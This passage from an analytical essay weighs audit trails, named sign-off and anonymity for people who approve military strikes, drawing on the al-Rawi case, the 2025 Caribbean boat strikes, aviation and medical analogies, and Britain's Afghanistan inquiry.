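Complete logs might not have settled the matter. The appeals judges objected as much to the lack of evidence about the guns as to gaps in the archive, and gunners can falsely record a military target. But with complete logs, the judges could have compared each impact with the recorded target, instead of with the nearest one anyone could identify fifteen years later. Firing reports that gave the gun, the range and the number of rounds would also have narrowed the argument over accuracy.

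### What Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family was told

Most people who lose relatives in an air strike will never see a trial, and a record matters to them mainly because it can explain what happened. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent, follows one such family. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car a few metres from Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student. His brother Anmar identified the remains, and the family needed two days to gather them.

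The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian death from that night's strikes, and Airwars established that it was al-Rawi's. Almost a year after the strike, his elder brother received a letter from the Pentagon, signed by the chief of staff of the US Air Force, expressing "deepest sympathies". It contained nothing about the circumstances of the strike or who would answer for it. Anmar said the US military paid the family no compensation. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered about £141 towards repairs to their house. "There has to be some sort of recognition and apology," Anmar told Airwars.

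The reporters also asked whether software had helped choose the target. Soon after the strikes, the chief technology officer of US Central Command had told Bloomberg that computer vision was helping find targets. A spokesperson told the reporters a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 the officer had described.

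Both statements can be true if the investigators found no mention of AI in files where nobody would have recorded it. This is the same difficulty as with the observers in Knin, and it makes the "no indication" almost worthless as evidence. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian-harm assessments and says that they address whether civilians died, not the technology used to choose the target. The military could therefore have a full investigation file on al-Rawi's death and still be unable to say how the car was chosen as a target.

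Better records would have removed one excuse for telling the family nothing, but they would not have obliged the Pentagon to speak, and it may well have known more than it put in the letter. Elsewhere, reviewers have used stored footage to correct the official account. In declassified Pentagon files, Airwars found cases in which reviewers checked better images and saw that the weapons that analysts thought they had seen were never there. They looked again only because someone had alleged civilian deaths, so the footage would not have helped the victims if the military had deleted it before the complaint arrived.

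Anmar asked for nothing that requires the name of the officer who approved the strike. A family could learn without it what the target was, why the military thought it lawful and whether anyone had noticed a young man standing nearby. A prosecutor, or a commander who wanted to discipline someone, would need the name. The victims' claim is therefore a stronger argument for audit logs than for named sign-off.

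### Records that no court sees

Sceptics can reply that courts and victims rarely get to see such records. Militaries classify their strike records, and the force that might be at fault decides what to keep and what to release. Ariav (2015) observes in *Hardly the Tadić of Targeting* that courts have only rarely ruled on legal questions arising from complex, intense combat. Gotovina's case is unusual because it reached an international court at all, and even then the tribunal could not get the papers, although states had a legal duty to assist it.

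Secrecy seems the more manageable of these obstacles. The tribunal kept several of Croatia's reports confidential while it used them, and a military can explain a strike to a family without revealing how it intercepted a phone call. The state's control of the records is harder to deal with. Judges could assume the worst whenever records go missing, which would give militaries a reason to preserve them. This might be fair in a dispute between a family and a state, but in a criminal trial it could punish the wrong party, because an individual is on trial while the state usually holds the archive. Gotovina's interests also differed from Croatia's. Croatian investigators seized material from members of his defence team, and his lawyers accused Croatia of trying to "manipulate, distort and conceal evidence".

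The sceptics also overlook readers outside the courts. Article 87 is addressed to states and their commanders, who can read classified files and are supposed to act on them. Military investigators can use a log the next day. Journalists sometimes get access years later, as when the US military released more than 1,000 civilian-harm assessments to The New York Times in 2022. These readers are less independent than a judge or get the records much later, so the sceptics are right that a log alone won't bring anyone to justice. But without a log, even a commander who wants to find out what happened may be unable to.

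Supporters of records could therefore ask for rules on keeping records as well as making them. A force might have to keep strike records for a fixed number of years, log every deletion, and deposit a sealed copy with a body outside the chain of command. Officers might write less under such rules, but that would need to be tested. Outside custody does not guarantee that records survive, since the artillery papers that the Russian colonel rescued in 1995 went missing while the UN held them.

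## The case that audit trails breed self-protection and misplaced blame

Sceptics doubt that strike records will stay as informative once rules make a military keep them, because officers know who reads these files after a bad strike and can write for that reader.

The strongest version of the argument doesn't require anyone to lie. Suppose the two people in Colonel Marsh's warehouse turn out to be children, and an inquiry faults Marsh for never opening the civilian-harm estimate. Within a week, every approver at that desk opens the estimate and leaves it on the screen for a minute. Their written reasons grow from one line to a page, mostly from a template. The analysts saw that a colleague escaped blame because of a chat message, so they report every doubt they have, and an approver who used to get two warnings a night gets thirty. Each new file looks better than Marsh's, but the approver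 may know less about the target. When another strike goes wrong, investigators may blame the one person who signed, because the file shows that person received many warnings.

*Defensive documentation* is records that people write chiefly to protect themselves from blame. Critics worry that these records take time away from the decision, make useful entries harder to find and lead investigators to the wrong person.

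### Checking the file instead of the work

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) how self-protective record-keeping can arise without bad faith. Auditors can rarely watch the work they judge and often lack the expertise to judge it, so they examine the organisation's own controls, checking whether it has a procedure and whether staff documented that they followed it. Organisations respond by producing things that auditors can examine. Sometimes this paperwork becomes a separate activity with little effect on the work, and sometimes it leads staff to favour tasks that leave good evidence. Power based his argument on British public services and finance and did not measure how common the problem is.

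Finley (2026) reported in *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* that the Pentagon's inspector general is examining American attacks on alleged drug boats, which had killed at least 193 people by May 2026. The inspector general will assess whether commands followed the six-phase targeting cycle but not whether the strikes were legal, even though staff could complete all six phases and still kill people whom the law protected.

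The review is still useful, because it would matter a great deal if a command had skipped target development, and validation is meant to include a check against the law of war. But a finding that everyone followed the cycle would be little evidence of whether the people on the boats were lawful targets. The evaluation was still open at the end of June, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress.

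### Passing blame down to the last human

The officials Christopher Hood described in *The Blame Game* (2011) actively steer blame away from themselves, whereas Power's auditors merely look in the wrong place. Hood, a political scientist at Oxford, argued that officials often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. They may claim that the harm was small or unforeseeable, follow a rigid protocol so that nobody can fault their judgment, or delegate the decisions that are most likely to go wrong.

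Delegation weakens the case for named sign-off. Requiring a signature seems to stop the hinting that Bandura complained about, but a superior can also delegate the signing. A general who does this has a document showing that a colonel decided, which is better protection than having no document. But generals also delegate because there may be too little time for them to approve a strike on a rocket launcher themselves, so the paperwork alone cannot establish why they delegated.

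*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the subordinate can then take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Much of the coverage blamed the pilots, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left them little practice at flying by hand and then gave them control in an emergency.

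The law can encourage misplaced blame. US regulations make pilots responsible for the aircraft even while software is flying it, as Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out. An officer who approves a target that software found and ranked is likewise formally in charge of a process that mostly took place out of sight.

The cases Elish describes show how the press and officials assigned blame after a few famous accidents, but not how often investigators misplace it. The Air France pilots did make serious mistakes. Elish's concept is also a stronger objection to some records than to others. If a record names only the final approver, the blame will fall on that person. In a case like the Minab school strike, a log that also identified who last checked the target database would help an investigator assign blame further up the chain. The danger of misplaced blame is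 therefore partly an argument for fuller logs, although they also give more people a reason to write defensively.

### Doctors who can be sued

Nobody has measured defensive documentation in a targeting cell, so sceptics use evidence from other professions, especially medicine. *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common*, a commentary for clinicians, defines defensive medicine as care that deviates from sound practice mainly because of worries about liability. It discusses a May 2003 postal survey, published in 2005, in which David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues asked 824 Pennsylvania doctors how often they practised this way. The doctors worked in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, including neurosurgery and obstetrics.

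Fox News reported that 93% of the doctors said they practised defensive medicine, and 92% ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals. Some also reported "avoidance behavior", which Newswise, a research news service, described as doctors distancing themselves from sources of legal risk. But the doctors were describing their own conduct during an insurance crisis. Several major insurers had left the state and premiums had risen sharply, so doctors who wanted the law changed had a reason to report defensive medicine.

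Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared how doctors treated patients who could sue and patients who could not. Active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their family members could, and anyone could sue over care in a civilian hospital. Patients' health might have affected which hospital they chose, so Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of base hospitals, which forced patients to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health.

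When patients could not sue, spending on hospital stays was about 5% lower, and the patients did no worse on any outcome the researchers could measure. Much of the difference seems to have come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study. Frakes and Gruber called this evidence "suggestive". However, their companion study of childbirth, *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (2021), found more caesareans among women who could not sue, so fear of a lawsuit does not always lead doctors to do more.

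The survey counted doctors and the hospital study counted dollars, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that almost everyone in a profession can feel the fear even if it changes their work only modestly. Officers might likewise complain bitterly about audit logs but still approve mostly the same strikes.

Doctors also have more reason to worry than officers who approve air strikes. Jena, Seabury and colleagues examined insurance data on 40,916 US physicians from 1991 to 2005 and found that 7.4% faced a malpractice claim in an average year, and 1.6% faced one that led to a payment. People living under an air strike have no comparable way to bring a claim against the officer who approved it. But fear may not follow the odds closely, and a court martial is worse than a malpractice claim.

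None of these studies looked at what doctors wrote down, which would be the closest parallel. Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) did analyse the electronic notes of one large US health system, and found that about half of the text repeated earlier notes on the same patient. But doctors copy text to save time and satisfy billing rules as well as to protect themselves, so we can't tell from this finding how much of the copying is defensive.

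### Why aviation protects pilots who report

Aviation changed its rules in response to the sceptics' worry. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain in Virginia on the way into Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

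The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots everywhere to report such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports and removed the names. If a pilot reports within ten days, the FAA generally waives fines and suspensions for unintentional violations, but not for crimes or accidents.

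Cockpit voice recorders raised a similar problem, because they capture everything a crew says at work. US law forbids the safety board that investigates crashes from publishing the audio, though the board can release a transcript of the relevant parts. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the recording to fine a pilot or suspend a licence. Investigators can hear what happened in the cockpit, and pilots can work without expecting the FAA to search through their conversations.

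These protections have drawbacks. The FAA gives up penalties it could otherwise impose. Once NASA removes the name, nobody can ask the pilot another question, and nobody can tell from voluntary reports how common an error is. Bereaved families cannot insist on the public release of a crew's last words.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, defended the general idea in *Just Culture* (2007). A *just culture* is a policy of not punishing honest, reported errors while punishing recklessness and intentional wrongdoing. Dekker's main concern was how to separate the two. Someone has to draw that line after the event, usually knowing how badly things turned out, and people will report their mistakes only if they trust whoever draws it. A prosecutor might regard Marsh's 50 seconds on the summary page as reckless, while a panel of officers from the same desk might consider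 it routine.

A military could copy the aviation model most easily for near misses. For example, an approver might cancel an attack at the last moment after noticing that the estimate is out of date. Nobody would have died, and a protected report could help other desks correct the same fault. A strike that killed civilians is more like a crash, which the FAA's waiver does not cover.

### Pilots, patients and the people under the bomb

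Careless airline pilots may die with their passengers, so they have a powerful reason to take care even when the regulator promises leniency. Marsh, at a desk far from the warehouse, has no such reason. Passengers also gain from the leniency, giving up some chance of seeing a pilot punished in exchange for safer flights.

Doctors do not share their patients' danger, but patients usually consent to treatment meant to help them, and if it goes wrong they can complain, ask for their records and often sue. People in a targeted building do not consent to the attack or share its risks with the officer who approves it, and they have no say in whether to give up punishment in return for better reporting. A military that wants to protect its approvers from punishment would therefore have to show that doing so saves the lives of people in such buildings, not merely that it makes officers more candid.

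The direction of the defensive behaviour may differ too. A frightened doctor usually orders another test, and the cost is mostly money. A frightened approver might check the building again or refuse the shot, which could save civilians or leave friendly troops under fire. But in a unit where careers suffer more from a missed target than from a dead bystander, the safe choice for the officer is to approve. Sceptics who say that audit trails make officers defensive need to specify what the officers expect to be blamed for. (Rewards for following procedure can distort decisions in yet another way.)

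### Who ordered the second strike

The attack on a boat in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025 is a public example of how naming individuals works when the records stay closed. US forces said a Venezuelan cartel was operating the boat. The first strike killed nine of the eleven people aboard. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that the other two clung to the capsized hull for about 45 minutes until a second missile killed them. Admiral Frank Bradley, who led the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered that missile after consulting the command's top lawyer. A lawmaker told Turse that Bradley said the lawyer had deemed it lawful and nobody in the room had objected.

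In late November *The Washington Post* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone aboard, and that Bradley had ordered the second strike to comply with it. Hegseth called the report fabricated. On 1 December the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Hegseth had authorised Bradley to conduct the strikes and that Bradley had acted within his authority. Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the briefing. NOTUS reported that the White House had named Bradley, not Hegseth, as the person who ordered the second strike, while the headline of Mitchell (2025) was *Hegseth Signed Off on Second Drug Boat Strike, Leavitt Says*.

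The next day, Pentagon press secretary Kingsley Wilson said more explicitly that Bradley had made the decision to strike again, according to the official news article *Pentagon Provides Update on Operation Southern Spear* (Olay, 2025). Hegseth told reporters that he had watched the first strike live, gone to another meeting and learned about the second a couple of hours later. He said he had wanted to "own that responsibility" for the first few strikes in the campaign, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth cites ‘fog of war’ in defending follow-on strike* (2025). But he credited the second strike to Bradley and called it the correct decision. President Trump said he had not known about the second strike. Yet Wilson also said that day that "the secretary and the president are the ones directing these strikes", according to Michigan Public's *White House defends strikes on boat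 survivors* (2025).

The administration presented all this as support for a commander. Hegseth called Bradley "an American hero" and wrote that he stood by the admiral's combat decisions. Critics thought Hegseth was shifting the blame to his subordinate. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, called it a "CYA moment" (slang for covering oneself) and said that Hegseth was responsible. *Concerns Grow That Hegseth, White House Aim to Scapegoat Admiral*, by Robertson and Copp, reports that unnamed officials feared Bradley would face the consequences alone. One official thought the White House statement had permanently damaged his reputation, whether or not he took the blame.

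Bradley's own account helped Hegseth. Members of both parties confirmed that he told lawmakers in a classified briefing on 4 December that nobody had ordered him to kill everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Admiral Denies ‘Kill All’ Order in Boat Strike, Lawmakers Say* (2025). But Smith, who attended, summarised the order as "Destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat", the Salina Post (2025) reported.

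Bradley's decision may also have followed from an earlier one. Raw Story's *Explosive report reveals Hegseth's pre-approved order ahead of strike on boat survivors* relays a *New York Times* report that Hegseth had approved plans for survivors before the campaign began. Under these plans, the military would try to rescue helpless survivors but would attack again if they did something hostile, such as contacting cartel members. Officials said one of the two men had radioed for help. If that is right, Hegseth set the criteria for attacking again and Bradley applied them, but a record of who ordered the second missile would contain only Bradley's name.

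This looks a lot like the delegation that Hood described, but the public evidence cannot settle whether it was. If Bradley held the authority and made the decision, naming him was accurate. The orders, the delegation of engagement authority and the recordings could settle the question. In October the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee published letters, sent weeks earlier, asking the Pentagon for the orders and videos, which it had not handed over by early December. Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign*, a list of questions for officials, asks who held engagement authority on 2 September. It also notes that official posts credited some strikes in the campaign to Hegseth and others to the president, and asks who decides which name to use.

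The case therefore only partly supports the sceptics. Senior officials did name a subordinate in connection with a disputed killing, but they did so in press statements, while the records that might have confirmed or corrected those statements stayed closed.

### When blame is too rare

A defender of named approval can reply that the sceptics' argument depends on officers fearing consequences, which have been slight in this campaign. A classified Justice Department memo argued that service members who take part in the strikes are immune from prosecution, according to Robertson and Copp. Flaherty (2025) reported in *House Republican drops his inquiry into Sept. 2 boat strikes* that the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee dropped his inquiry within days of Bradley's briefing. Turse (2026) reported in *Total Whitewash* that government officials called the Pentagon's civilian-casualty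 report, which left out everyone killed on the boats, a "joke". If the military classifies everyone it kills as a combatant, it has no civilian deaths to blame anyone for. This campaign is not unique, since the Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

Protection from blame can also hide recklessness. In the military hospitals, immunity did no measurable harm on average, but there could still have been a few dangerous doctors whom lawsuits would have exposed. A just culture is supposed to find out whether an error was honest before excusing it. Blanket immunity skips that step, and so does counting casualties on the assumption that nobody was a civilian. An approver who never looks at the evidence is then treated the same as one who looked carefully and was deceived.

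The sceptics can accept much of this and still object to who gets blamed. Bradley faced low odds of prosecution, but his name was widely reported before any inquiry had established what the orders said. Secrecy did not help him either. Good Morning America reported that, after the December briefing, a Democratic congressman said Bradley supported releasing the video. Hegseth refused to make it public.

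## The case for shielding the names of those who approve and fire

Admiral Bradley was already a public figure when the White House named him. Most people who approve or carry out attacks are not, and militaries usually try to keep their names out of the news. Supporters of this secrecy can accept named sign-off inside the force but object to outsiders learning the names.

### Reprisals against crews and families

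The most common reason given for shielding names is that an enemy might attack the crews or their families at home. Kristin Goodwin, a retired general who flew B-2s and commanded a bomber wing, recalled in *Pilots Who Conducted Iran Strikes Invited to White House on July 4* (2025) that al-Qaida once put 50 of her airmen on a target list. Air Force Times' *ISIS-linked hackers claim to release personal information of U.S. drone pilots* (2016) reported a similar list, which the Pentagon would not authenticate. In May 2026 Handala, an Iran-linked hacking group, claimed to have identified 69 Israeli navy officers and offered $100,000 for each, according to Oneindia's *Iranian Handala EXPOSES 69 Israeli Navy Officers, $100K BOUNTY Announced* (2026). Some of these threats may be bluster, but a military cannot reasonably wait until someone is killed to take them seriously, and drone crews who drive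 home after a shift have little protection there.

American practice on withholding names is fairly loose. When the Air Force gave medals to five drone crew members in July 2018, it published only their ranks and first names. A spokeswoman told Szoldra (*Why Did The Air Force Withhold The Names Of 5 Drone Operators*, 2018) that withholding surnames was a "practice" and not official policy, and that either the airman or the commander could decide. The Air Force also released a photograph of the five.

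Since 1999 the U.S. Code's *Personnel in overseas, sensitive, or routinely deployable units* has let the Secretary of Defense withhold from the public the names, ranks and titles of people in such units. It does not let officials withhold them from Congress, so a legislator can ask who approved a strike even when a journalist has no right to know.

Governments sometimes relax the secrecy when publicity suits them. In 2025 the White House invited the pilots who had bombed Iran to its Fourth of July celebration, which worried Goodwin and other former pilots. If a force introduces its crews to the public after a success but withholds their names for safety when a strike goes wrong, outsiders have reason to doubt that safety is its only concern.

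Secrecy also can't stop an enemy from naming somebody. In March 2026 Iranian embassies published the names and photographs of the two most senior officers of the destroyer USS Spruance, calling them criminals who had ordered the missile strike on the Minab school, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Iran names two US officers over Minab school strike, shares images* (2026). If outdated target data led to the strike, as findings cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) suggest, the decisive mistake may have been made far from the ship. An anonymous approver would be safe from the embassies' posts, but the two officers were easy to accuse because command of a warship is a public position.

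### Foreign courts and Israel's media rules

Israel restricted the identification of its soldiers in January 2025 mainly because of the risk of legal action against them abroad. A reservist on holiday in Brazil had left abruptly after a judge ordered police to investigate allegations that he had committed war crimes in Gaza. The Hind Rajab Foundation, a Belgium-based group that tracks Israeli soldiers, had made the complaint. In an interview reported by KVIA, the reservist said the foundation had used a 500-page document to accuse him of murdering thousands of children, and that its only evidence was a picture of him in uniform in Gaza.

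Under the Israeli military's new rules, soldiers of the rank of colonel and below cannot show their faces or give their full names in interviews, according to The Japan Times (2025). Pilots and special forces already faced similar limits. Ynetnews' *IDF to conceal identities of combat troops amid global legal threats* puts the cut-off higher, at brigadier general, and adds that the army would not alter existing footage. L'Orient Today's *Israeli military tightens media rules over war crimes prosecution concern* also reports that nobody may link an interviewed soldier to a specific combat event.

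Fear of prosecution is a weaker reason for secrecy than fear of murder. If the reservist described the evidence fairly, anonymity would have spared him an ordeal. But it would equally protect a soldier who had committed a crime, because a prosecutor would need to link the soldier to the event. The legal danger was also modest at the time. JNS's *IDF troops ordered to hide face, name in media* counted 12 such cases in several countries, none of which had produced an arrest warrant.

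The rules concern the media, so an Israeli military investigator can presumably still find out who was where. Whether the rules are defensible therefore depends a good deal on how seriously Israel investigates its own soldiers. Foreign complainants lose little if it investigates properly, but otherwise the rules may close off the only other route to a court.

### The blank round

Another argument is that it may seem unfair to leave a killing on the conscience of the one person who fired, when a state or an army decided on it. For this reason, some firing squads keep even the shooters from knowing which of them fired live rounds.

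Utah used five volunteer police officers to execute Ronnie Lee Gardner in June 2010. One of their rifles held a blank so that nobody would know who had fired the fatal shots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Utah firing squad executes 2-time killer* (2010). The state also kept the officers' names from the public. UC Davis School of Law's *The Executioner's Conscience* describes that secrecy as easy to understand, since opinion about the death penalty may change, but describes Utah's decision to withhold information from the executioners themselves as more puzzling.

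When one of a firing squad's five rifles is loaded with a blank, each shooter can think "perhaps it wasn't me", but the blank gives them little excuse. Each has an 80% chance of holding a live rifle, and an experienced marksman may notice that a blank recoils less.

Other states keep the shooters' names secret but let the shooters know that they fired live rounds. Fixler reports in *Idaho to rely on law enforcement volunteers for firing squad executions* that Idaho's protocol of June 2026 gives all three shooters a live round and allows only the prisons director and a deputy to know who they are. Idaho first looked into a remote-operated system, partly to spare prison staff, but did not adopt one. Its shooters will know that they fired at a man's heart, but they may not know whose bullet killed him because they fire in unison.

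South Carolina also loads every rifle. When it executed Mikal Mahdi in 2025, his body had two wounds instead of three. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a doctor's note on the autopsy suggested two bullets had entered through one wound, while Mahdi's lawyers argued that the shooters had botched the execution. The number of wounds was useful evidence because everybody knew how many live rounds there should have been. Shooters who do not know whether their own rifles were loaded cannot reliably say whether they missed.

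The firing squad's blank would be a bad model for attacks in war because it is meant to diffuse responsibility, which Bandura warned about. An execution can perhaps tolerate this, because a court has already decided that the prisoner will die and nobody wants the shooters to reconsider the evidence. But a military relies on an engagement authority to reconsider it, and the Reaper crews whom Lee interviewed sometimes refused to shoot. An approver who could think "perhaps it wasn't my approval" would have less reason to look closely. Hiding a name from outsiders does not have this effect, since the approver still knows who approved.

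### Ciphers at the Afghanistan inquiry

Britain's inquiry into its special forces shows how a state can examine killings without publishing names. The inquiry, chaired by Lord Justice Haddon-Cave, is investigating whether the troops unlawfully killed people during detention raids in Afghanistan between 2010 and 2013. Its published material identifies special forces witnesses by codes instead of names. In January 2025 the Attorney General's Office's *Media Advisory Notice* reminded journalists that they must not identify seven of these witnesses.

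Haddon-Cave ordered the anonymity in August 2023. He found compelling evidence that identification could put people at real risk of serious harm. He also accepted that anyone identified would have to leave the special forces, and that naming people could damage recruitment and morale for a long time. Much of the evidence for this is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much naming people would affect recruitment.

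In February 2026 the BBC asked the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan to let it name two retired senior officers. The inquiry's *Open Ruling on the BBC's Further Application dated 2 February 2026* (2026) records the BBC's argument that the press had already named both men widely, and that the government and one of the officers had each published that officer's role online. The bereaved Afghan families supported the BBC. They told the inquiry that both men had heard allegations of murder and failed to report them, and that secrecy had "created conditions in which lethal conduct" by the special forces "was perpetrated and tolerated". Lawyers for the military witnesses disputed that the two had played a pivotal role and said that naming the officers would endanger them.

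Haddon-Cave refused for now, because he thought it would be unfair to single out particular witnesses before hearing all the evidence, and he did not think the ciphers stopped the public from following the proceedings. He had said in 2023 that senior officers, and people who might face adverse findings or allegations of a cover-up, would need more careful consideration, and he intends to return to this at the end. According to 5RB's *BBC successful in reporting restriction challenge at Afghanistan Inquiry*, he let the media report in the meantime that two of the ciphers stood for the SAS and the SBS, because there was no evidence that naming these regiments would materially increase the risk.

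The families' argument is the most serious objection to shielding anyone. If a unit kills unlawfully and its commanders ignore it, secrecy protects the commanders along with the soldiers. But the argument is much stronger against shielding people who supervise than people who fire. A senior officer usually has a public career, more power over what others report and less need for secrecy to keep working. The Israeli rules also depend on rank, though a cut-off at colonel would still shield the hypothetical Colonel Marsh, who approved an attack but did not fire.

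### Police officers on trial

British politicians have argued more openly about the same trade-off in policing. Martyn Blake, a London firearms officer, shot and killed Chris Kaba in 2022. A judge refused to keep Blake's name secret after prosecutors charged him with murder, and a jury acquitted him in 2024. Parliament then passed the Crime and Policing Act, which creates a presumption that courts will conceal the identity of firearms officers on trial for shootings in the line of duty. The presumption lasts until conviction, and a judge can decide against it. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide, listed this part as not yet in force.

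The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says these officers and their families face a higher risk from gangs than other defendants do. A peer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) said the officers cannot choose which incidents they attend and cannot take legal advice before they fire. Some people who approve air strikes are in a similar position, but an officer approving a planned attack has days to decide and a lawyer to consult.

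Opponents doubted that the law was necessary. The Society of Editors' *Society joins press freedom bodies in calling on Shabana Mahmood* quotes a coalition of press groups saying that courts could already grant anonymity when necessary, and that rumour would replace reporting. The factsheet partly supports the first point, acknowledging that courts already routinely granted firearms officers anonymity. Other peers proposed an amendment, published by UK Parliament, that would have required a real risk to someone's safety or real harm to the public interest, and would have limited courts to the least restrictive order that dealt with it.

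That alternative seems better suited to military records than a blanket presumption, because it requires someone to assess the danger in each case. Still, the British law hides less than military secrecy usually does. The court knows who the defendant is, reporters can describe the evidence, and the protection ends if the jury convicts. These limits on secrecy depend on a prosecution, and most strikes never lead to one.

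### A code on the record and a separate key

A military could try to get the benefits of both positions by concealing names from the public while making sure investigators can always recover them. Suppose the log of the warehouse strike listed "EA-4417" as having approved the attack at 01:42. A separate register, which nobody at the targeting desk can read, would identify EA-4417 as Colonel Marsh. Written rules would state who may look up the name and on what grounds, and the system would record every attempted lookup, including those that fail.

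If Marsh keeps one code for a whole tour, a reviewer can see that EA-4417 approved four strikes that killed civilians, without learning that EA-4417 is Marsh. But anyone with the duty roster could soon work that out by comparing shifts. A new code for every strike would be harder to trace to Marsh, but then only the holder of the register could see that one person had approved all four. A login, a voice on the radio or a job title can also reveal a name that the approval line conceals, so these would need attention too.

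The rules for opening the register might look like this invented set.

| Reason for the request | Who decides | What the person asking learns |
|---|---|---|
| A family asks why a relative died | The register's keeper, with an appeal to a judge | The target, the reasons and any findings, but no name |
| A reviewer suspects a pattern | The register's keeper | Whether the same person approved several strikes |
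| An investigator has credible evidence of a crime | A judge | The name, in confidence |
| A court convicts the approver | Nobody needs to | The name, in public |

The Afghanistan inquiry already does some of this. Haddon-Cave, not the Ministry of Defence, decides what to restrict, and the law requires him to weigh the harm a restriction would prevent, its effect on public concern, and any delay or cost. However, he must accept the ministry's assessment of the damage to national security unless it is irrational or unsupported by evidence, so the institution under investigation still has a lot of influence over what stays secret. The inquiry also gave its ciphers to people investigators had already found, whereas a code in a strike log would help only if staff had entered the right person in the register that night.

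### Who holds the key

A commander is the most convenient person to keep the register but probably the worst choice, because the commander may share the blame for a bad strike and could look up who had cancelled an attack or complained about one. An inspector general or the military police would be more independent, but they belong to the same ministry as the commander. A judge or an outside registrar would be safest from pressure, although an urgent inquiry in a war zone might have to wait for them.

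An inquiry can keep evidence secret from the military itself. Haddon-Cave set up "Green" hearings for the inquiry's most restricted evidence, which no military personnel are allowed to see, according to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Ruling on the approach in principle to Restricted closed hearings*. A witness known as IIA126 challenged his exclusion, and in August 2026 the High Court refused him wider disclosure ahead of the full hearing (*Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan*, Solicitors Journal, 2026). Such an arrangement could protect an analyst who had warned against a strike and feared colleagues more than the enemy. But it also makes the process less fair to a person who may face criticism and cannot see some of the evidence.

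A single leak can expose every name in a register. In February 2022 a British official accidentally released a database of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied for resettlement. It included case notes with the personal data of special forces members and spies, according to the BBC's *British spies and SAS named in Afghan data breach*, and the government did not notice the leak until August 2023. Logging lookups does not protect the names in a copy that has already leaked. Splitting the key so that two of three keepers must cooperate to open the register would reduce the risk, as would keeping a separate register for each command.

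Victims should be able to start the process, because otherwise it depends on the force suspecting itself. The Afghan families could argue for disclosure only because a public inquiry existed, about a decade after the killings. Under the invented rules, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's brother could have asked for the reasons behind the strike and appealed if the keeper refused, but he could not have demanded the approver's name. A family that believes the approver committed murder would find this unsatisfactory and would need at least the right to ask a judge to order an investigation.

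### When only the commander can ask

A code might preserve the approver's sense of responsibility while removing much of the pressure to take care. Marsh would still know who approved the attack, so a code should not prevent the self-condemnation that Bandura thought restrains people. The laboratory research on anonymity and aggression also doesn't transfer easily to someone whose superiors know who they are.

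The expectation of being questioned is more fragile. If only the commander will ask Marsh about the strike, Marsh has good reason to hit the right building and respect the night restriction. But Marsh's reason to ask about the two people on the motorcycle depends on what the commander cares about. A commander who wants the rockets destroyed before morning may mind a delay more than two unexplained deaths.

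An outside keeper would change this only if officers expected the register to be opened. Each year, a force could publish the number of requests to open it and how many succeeded, without naming anybody. If no request succeeded during a campaign with many civilian deaths, officers would reasonably conclude that the code protected them from everyone except their own superiors.

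## Whether being identifiable improves judgment

The four views of named sign-off differ first on whether identifying approvers improves their judgment, and the managerial case for naming depends on the answer. They also differ on whether to judge approvers by how they decided or by the outcome, and on whether human approval means much at machine speed. Their other differences are over what records reveal after a bad strike, whether people keep them honestly, and whether official rules produce records that anyone can use. Psychologists and accounting researchers have studied for decades how being identifiable affects people's judgment, but hardly ever with soldiers.

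### Preparing to explain oneself

One experiment separates several effects often lumped together as "accountability". Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their thoughts and positions on four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected no follow-up. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. The experimenters described this partner as liberal or as conservative, or gave no description.

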